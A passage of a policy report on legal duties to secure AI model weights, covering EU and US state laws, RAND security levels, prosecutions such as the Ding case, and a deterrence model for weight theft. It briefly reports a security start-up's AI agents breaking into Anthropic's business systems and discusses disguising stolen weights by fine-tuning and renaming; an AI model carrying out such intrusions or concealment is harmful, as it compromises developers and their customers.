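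Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that its security is adequate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the security chapter might influence what people expect of developers worldwide.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is enough to affect a decision about whether to spend $40 million on an upgrade.

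| Source of the duty | Who has to report | Must they report a human theft that has hurt nobody? | Deadline for the first report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
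| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | The same | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Probably not | "Without undue delay" | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it | Yes | 5 days | None of its own, but Article 55 still applies |

### RAND's five security levels

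Whether security is "adequate" depends on which attackers a developer has to stop. The most widely used scale, from RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, has five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each describes a system that can probably stop a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
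| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services in ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The best intelligence services in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

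RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years of work and the government's help. The levels measure resistance to attack, so a developer can't prove that it has reached one just by buying the right equipment.

Developers have said fairly little about where they stand on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security was designed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers who don't work for a state. It excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers from that aim. This is close to SL3 but weaker against insiders, whom RAND groups with criminal syndicates.

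Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These were recommendations for the whole industry, not claims about Google's own data centres. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists security controls without placing them on RAND's scale. In these documents, none of the three companies claimed to be safe from a determined intelligence service.

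The EU code came close to adopting RAND's scale. A March 2025 draft would have required signatories to meet at least SL3 or an equivalent. The final version lets each company define its own "security goal", but the goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. These are much the same attackers that SL3 covers, but the code is less clear about how well a company must resist them.

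The code is much more specific about methods. It expects signatories to keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weight files, watch for unusual copying and restrict which software can access the files. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also covers physical security and insider risks. Signatories can use other methods if they are equally effective.

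### Secrecy and public frameworks

The reasonable measures that trade secret law requires are only a minimum. A court asks whether the owner did enough to deserve protection against the person who took the secret, not whether the security was proportionate to the harm a stolen model could do.

The new duties could still affect trade secret cases. If a developer promises in its framework to restrict access to weights and then lets hundreds of employees download them, a defendant accused of stealing them will cite the framework as evidence that the developer's security measures were unreasonable. A court could still find the measures reasonable, since a company can fall short of an ambitious promise and do more than most. But developers would have another reason to promise little in public.

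A framework that described the defences too precisely could also help attackers, so all three states let developers remove whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity. A developer can say that it encrypts stored weights, for example, without revealing who holds the keys. It must explain in general terms what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Incident reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws, but officials may pass them to other parts of government. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before sharing a report, while New York's office "may consider" that risk "at its discretion". New York's rule gives the developer less control over who reads a report, but it probably doesn't destroy the secrecy of its contents, because the state also exempts the forwarded copies from disclosure.

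Redaction makes it hard for the public to judge how good the security is. Illinois has the best answer. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and lets the auditor read the unredacted documents. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

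The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An audit should catch a developer that falsely claims to encrypt its weights, but it is less likely to catch one whose framework is too weak, because the auditor checks compliance and the law sets no minimum standard.

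EU signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, which must keep confidential information secret. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has drafted a sample framework that covers both the EU code and SB 53. METR interprets the code as requiring companies to describe how they will meet the security commitment. One document can therefore satisfy both the code and SB 53, with a fuller version for the regulator and a shorter one for the public.

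### When the developer publishes the weights

Guarding model weights makes no sense once anyone can download them. The state laws avoid this problem by covering only "unreleased" weights. Article 55 of the AI Act has no such limit, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. Read literally, Article 55 would require a company to protect weights it had already made public.

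The code solves this by ending the security commitment when the weights become available for public download or the company securely deletes them. Until then, a developer has to protect weights it plans to publish like any others. If Moonshot AI had signed the code, it would have had to protect the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for the short period between the model's launch and the release of the weights.

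The commitment also doesn't apply to a closed model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. The repealed export rule had a similar exclusion, but it was based on the number of training operations rather than on capabilities. Comparing capabilities fits the purpose better but is harder, because a closed model may be worse than the best open model at mathematics but better at designing viruses. By its own terms, the code must be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so a company should not rely on the exemption if its model is more dangerous in any important respect.

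The exemption could let a signatory stop applying the code's security measures to a new model within a year, if open models trail closed ones by only a few months in all the capabilities that matter, as they seem to in hacking.

The code also doesn't specify who must have published the weights for a company's commitment to end. If a thief posts them on a popular website, the company could argue that they are now "publicly available for download" and that its commitment is over. That seems right once copies are everywhere, but a company shouldn't abandon its defences while the link may still be taken down. A leak could also affect other companies, because they would compare their own models with the stolen one, now free to download, and every weaker closed model might lose the code's protection.

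A developer that publishes its weights still has other duties. The state laws require a large developer to assess catastrophic risks before it makes a new model available, and the EU code requires it to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Without these duties, a company could avoid the cost of securing a dangerous model by publishing its weights.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

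In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents reached internal messages and salary records. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no weights, source code or conversations were affected. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the danger and broken the rules of Anthropic's reward programme for finding security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for such research.

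Anthropic would not have had to report the breach under SB 53, because the agents did not reach any weights and nobody was injured. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and would not have required a report either. The EU code probably didn't require one from Anthropic, since the breach did not involve its models' weights. But the code's reporting rule also mentions cyberattacks, so whichever company supplied the model behind Cathedral's agents may have had to consider whether the breach was serious enough to report.

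Ordinary privacy law is more likely to have applied. If the exposed details belonged to people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gave Anthropic 72 hours to notify a data-protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put those people at risk.

Unauthorised use of a model doesn't trigger the state laws' rule on weights either, because the statutes refer to unauthorised access to the weights. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly got into Claude Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes them as members of a private online forum. They could only send the model questions.

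If Cathedral's agents had instead copied the weights of Anthropic's best model, the EU code would have required a report within five days. SB 53 would still have required none until someone was hurt. US securities law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but Anthropic's shares were not yet trading in October, so this rule would not have applied. If a listed developer's weights were stolen today, California's emergency office might first learn of the theft from the company's disclosure to shareholders.

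## Which law deters which kind of thief

The new security laws allow fines against a developer that breaks its own promises about guarding its weights. Criminal law can send the thief to prison, which matters because hardly any engineer could afford to compensate the developer for a stolen model. No prosecutor seems to have charged anyone with stealing the weights of a large AI model, so the best evidence on deterrence comes from other cases at AI companies.

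### The offences and their maximum penalties

The main American statute is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Section 1832 of title 18 punishes people who steal a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner. Section 1831 applies if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents, and it carries a longer sentence. Both sections cover attempts, so prosecutors can charge someone who tried to copy the weights and failed.

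The table gives the maximum for an individual on a single count.

| Law | Prison | Fine | Main civil sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | 15 years | $5 million | Injunction and damages, up to tripled, in a trade secret suit |
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | 10 years | $250,000 | The same |
| Breaking into a computer to take information for profit (section 1030) | 5 years, or 10 for a repeat offence | $250,000 | Damages for certain losses, and an injunction |
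| Copyright infringement for profit | 5 years, or 10 for a repeat offence | $250,000 | Injunction, and actual or statutory damages |
| Export-control violation | 20 years | $1 million | A government penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, and loss of export privileges |
| European database right | The directive sets none; 3 years in France | €300,000 in France | Injunction and damages |

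Companies face much larger fines. Under section 1832, a company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. For a model that cost $500 million to develop, the maximum fine could be $1.5 billion.

Computer-crime law works better against outsiders than insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he had permission to use the database, even though his reason was corrupt. Unlike a hacker, an engineer who copies weights from a folder she is allowed to open for her work has much the same defence.

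Prosecutors in a copyright case would have to persuade a judge that copyright covers weights. They would also have to prove that the defendant infringed wilfully, and he could argue that he did not knowingly break a rule no court had confirmed.

Export-control offences carry the longest sentences, but most transfers of weights have needed no licence since November 2026. Prosecutors have mostly brought these charges against people who smuggle hardware. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), for example, announced charges against four people over Nvidia chips sent to China.

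Actual sentences are often far below the maximum. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man who had conspired to steal chip designs in Arizona was sentenced to time served. Sabotage can bring longer sentences. According to the Department of Justice, Davis Lu received four years for planting destructive code on his former employer's network.

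### United States v. Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. Starting on 21 May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account for almost a year. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These are designs for the machines that train and run models, and none of the charges concerned model weights.

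The original charges, described in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, allege that the defendant copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them without Google's leak-detection software catching it. A thief couldn't take model weights this way, because a terabyte of numbers is too large to paste into a notes app.

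A start-up in China offered Ding the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, and he spent five months in the country helping it raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. A Chinese venture capital firm, MiraclePlus, bought 7% of it, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). In November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. One of its documents referred to Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In early December a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days, which made it look as if he was at work in California.

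Google had guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors. But it learned about the Beijing presentation only on 29 December 2023, when its security staff received a tip, The Wire China reports. That was 19 months after the first upload. Prosecutors said Google had noticed a smaller upload earlier in December and accepted Ding's signed assurance that he had kept nothing. They also said he had bought a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January and arrested him in March.

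In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google worker on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)).

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Section 1831 requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that. He had ruled before the trial that the government doesn't need to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

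Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he planned to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. He applied in late 2023, months after the main uploads had ended, which may have weakened that evidence. The ruling makes section 1831 harder to use against engineers who steal for their own start-ups because, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government.

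The seven theft counts could still have brought up to 70 years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

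Ding copied files for almost a year without anyone noticing, and his sentence was a tenth of the maximum for one count, so an engineer tempted to do the same might conclude that the risk is modest. But Ding also spent two and a half years under prosecution and will struggle to find a similar job, which would put off many engineers even without a prison sentence.

### The recording device at OpenAI

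On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, checking behind the television (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)).

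FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They said he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

On 24 November a judge agreed to release the defendant on a $1 million bond. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to assume their investigation was over (凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026)). The next stage of the case is due in January 2027. OpenAI said it had no indication that the defendant had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

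The charge doesn't require prosecutors to show that the device captured a trade secret, which makes it easier to prove than the charges against Ding. OpenAI also found the device quickly, perhaps because, unlike a copied file, it was a physical object behind a television in a room that people used.

### Deterrence as a calculation

A thief who weighed the risks rationally would compare the gain with the expected penalty:

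expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of being within a court's reach × penalty

Detection means the developer notices the theft. Attribution means the developer can show who took or used the weights. Each chance assumes the previous step succeeded. The penalty includes prison, fines, damages and a ruined career, all converted into money. Every number in this table is invented.

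| Thief | Detection | Attribution | Reach | Penalty | Expected penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 60% | 90% | 90% | $5 million | $2.4 million | $2 million |
| American rival | 50% | 5% | 90% | $2 billion | $45 million | $400 million |
| Criminal group abroad | 70% | 20% | 5% | $20 million | $140,000 | $10 million |
| Foreign intelligence service | 30% | 50% | 0.1% | $100 million | $15,000 | $1 billion |

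On these numbers, the law deters only the employee, and by a small margin. If she thought the penalty would be worth $2 million if punished, perhaps because she had read about Ding's sentence, her expected penalty would fall to just under $1 million, and the theft would look worthwhile.

None of the three chances is near zero for an employee who stays in the United States. If she flies to a country that will not extradite her, the chance that a court can reach her might drop to 5%, and the expected penalty to $135,000. Early detection also matters because it lets investigators act before she leaves. The FBI searched Ding's home one day before his flight and arrested Alfozan three days before his.

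In an earlier case, the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* announced charges over users' private information passed to Saudi officials. One of the employees, Ali Alzabarah, left for Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him in 2015 and has never stood trial. The other, Ahmad Abouammo, was still in the United States and was sentenced to three and a half years in prison in 2022.

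The law does little to deter the American rival because the theft is very unlikely to be traced to it. The developer may know that its weights were stolen without learning that a competitor is running them. A court could easily reach the rival if the developer had enough evidence to bring a case.

Criminal groups abroad are hard to prosecute. Investigators do identify hackers by name, sometimes years later, but many live in countries that will not extradite them. Some also have official protection. The Department of Justice alleges that i-Soon, a Chinese company, sometimes hacked at the request of Chinese ministries and at other times hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell the ministries the data.

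A foreign intelligence service has almost nothing to fear from an American court. Criminal charges can keep its officers from travelling to some countries, but that is unlikely to deter a government that wants the weights.

The calculation doesn't account for prosecutors' discretion over which cases to bring. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved another country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). More importantly, it doesn't account for the fact that thieves respond to the risk they believe they face. A developer that keeps its monitoring secret may catch more thieves than one that advertises it, but it will deter fewer.

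### Whether certainty deters more than severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the punishment. But the economist Gary Becker, who introduced this approach to crime in 1968, noted that real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

Later research mostly supports him. In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that likely arrest deters crime than that lengthening already long sentences does. One reason may be that people care less about the distant future, so a tenth year in prison deters less than the first. Delay also weakens the threat, and Chhabria sentenced Ding more than four years after the first upload.

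Severity still has some effect. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would also serve the rest of the old sentence. The economists Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each extra month a person had left to serve reduced reoffending by roughly 1%.

Most of this research concerns street crime, and a well-paid engineer may respond differently. She has more to lose from any conviction, which suggests that the first few months of a sentence would matter most to her. There is also a practical case for making punishment more certain, because certainty has more room to improve. Doubling the American rival's penalty to $4 billion would raise its expected penalty from $45 million to $90 million, still far below the gain. Raising the chance of attribution from 5% to 50% would raise the expected penalty to $450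 million, enough to deter the theft.

Congress can lengthen sentences with a single vote, but improving attribution takes years of work on access logs, planted replies, methods for comparing models and protection for employees who report a theft. A longer maximum sentence would probably have done little to deter Ding, since his sentence was far below the existing maximum.

### Ranking the laws

The ranking below covers first thieves and later recipients. It assumes that the weights were secret when someone took them.

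| Who | Strongest law | Next strongest | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Trade secret law | Export controls, if she sends the file to a restricted recipient | Copyright, database right |
| Rival within a court's reach | Trade secret law | Copyright, if a court recognises it | Export controls |
| Criminal group abroad | Computer-crime law | Trade secret law | Copyright, database right |
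| Foreign intelligence service | Sanctions and export controls, against companies that help it | None | All private claims |
| Buyer who knows the file is stolen | Trade secret law | Copyright, if a court recognises it | Export controls, unless the buyer is restricted |
| Company that downloads the file after a public leak | Copyright, if a court recognises it | Database right, for a European developer whose weights qualify | Trade secret law |
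| Website that hosts the file | Copyright, through takedown notices | EU rules on illegal content | American trade secret law |

Trade secret law is the strongest deterrent for employees and rivals because it combines a credible threat of prosecution with large damages, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the weights have an author. It is also the strongest deterrent for buyers who know that the file is stolen.

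Recognising copyright in weights would do little to deter whoever first steals them, since that person already risks prison. It could do much more to deter a company that downloads a leaked model and openly sells access to it. Such a company has a known address and often discloses which model it uses, so its use is easy to detect and attribute. Its expected penalty is low today mainly because it has probably broken no law.

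Computer-crime law is a stronger deterrent to the criminal group than trade secret law, because a break-in is easier to prove than the value and secrecy of what the group took. The difference hardly matters while the group's members stay beyond the reach of law enforcement.

### Sanctions against foreign companies

The ranking may understate what governments can do to foreign companies. A government can cut a company off from investors, suppliers or customers without arresting its managers.

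In Ding's case, for example, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three funds or companies connected with MiraclePlus on 19 October 2026. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, which requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five organisations or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

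These sanctions reached an investor that no prosecutor had charged, which gives other venture capital firms a reason to ask where a founder got his technology. But the sanctions came almost three years after Ding's presentation in Beijing, and after an investigation by the Justice Department and the FBI had established who was responsible.

The Entity List can hurt more, because an AI company that loses access to American chips may struggle to train its next model. Listing a company also requires less proof than convicting it. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens American security or foreign policy, and they can rely on intelligence they would not show a jury.

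The United States can also keep products out of its market. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court let the International Trade Commission block imports of railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with stolen manufacturing secrets, even though the theft took place in China. The Commission could presumably block imports of a robot that ran on stolen weights, but not a chatbot delivered online, because the same court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the Commission has no power over files sent into the country electronically.

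The threat of sanctions deters a foreign company more if it relies on American chips and customers. In another invented example, such a company could gain $400 million from stolen weights but would lose $2 billion if sanctions cut it off. The developer has a 50% chance of noticing the theft. If it does, the government has a 60% chance of tracing the weights to the company and then a 70% chance of imposing sanctions. The expected loss is $420 million, enough to deter the company. If the company has its own chips and sells only at home, sanctions might cost it $100 million, and the expected loss falls to $21 million, too little to deter it.

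A thief can also hide where a model came from by fine-tuning it, renaming it and offering it only through a service. If that cuts the chance of tracing the weights from 60% to 5%, the expected loss for the company with $2 billion at stake falls from $420 million to $35 million. This is also a serious weakness for sanctions, which a government can impose without going to court but only on a target it has identified.

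Even with the disguise, an expert with both files can usually match them by weight fingerprinting, so the company can't safely publish its version. It also has to trust every engineer who knows where the model came from. Ding was caught after someone told Google that he had presented his company to investors, and nobody had to analyse a model.
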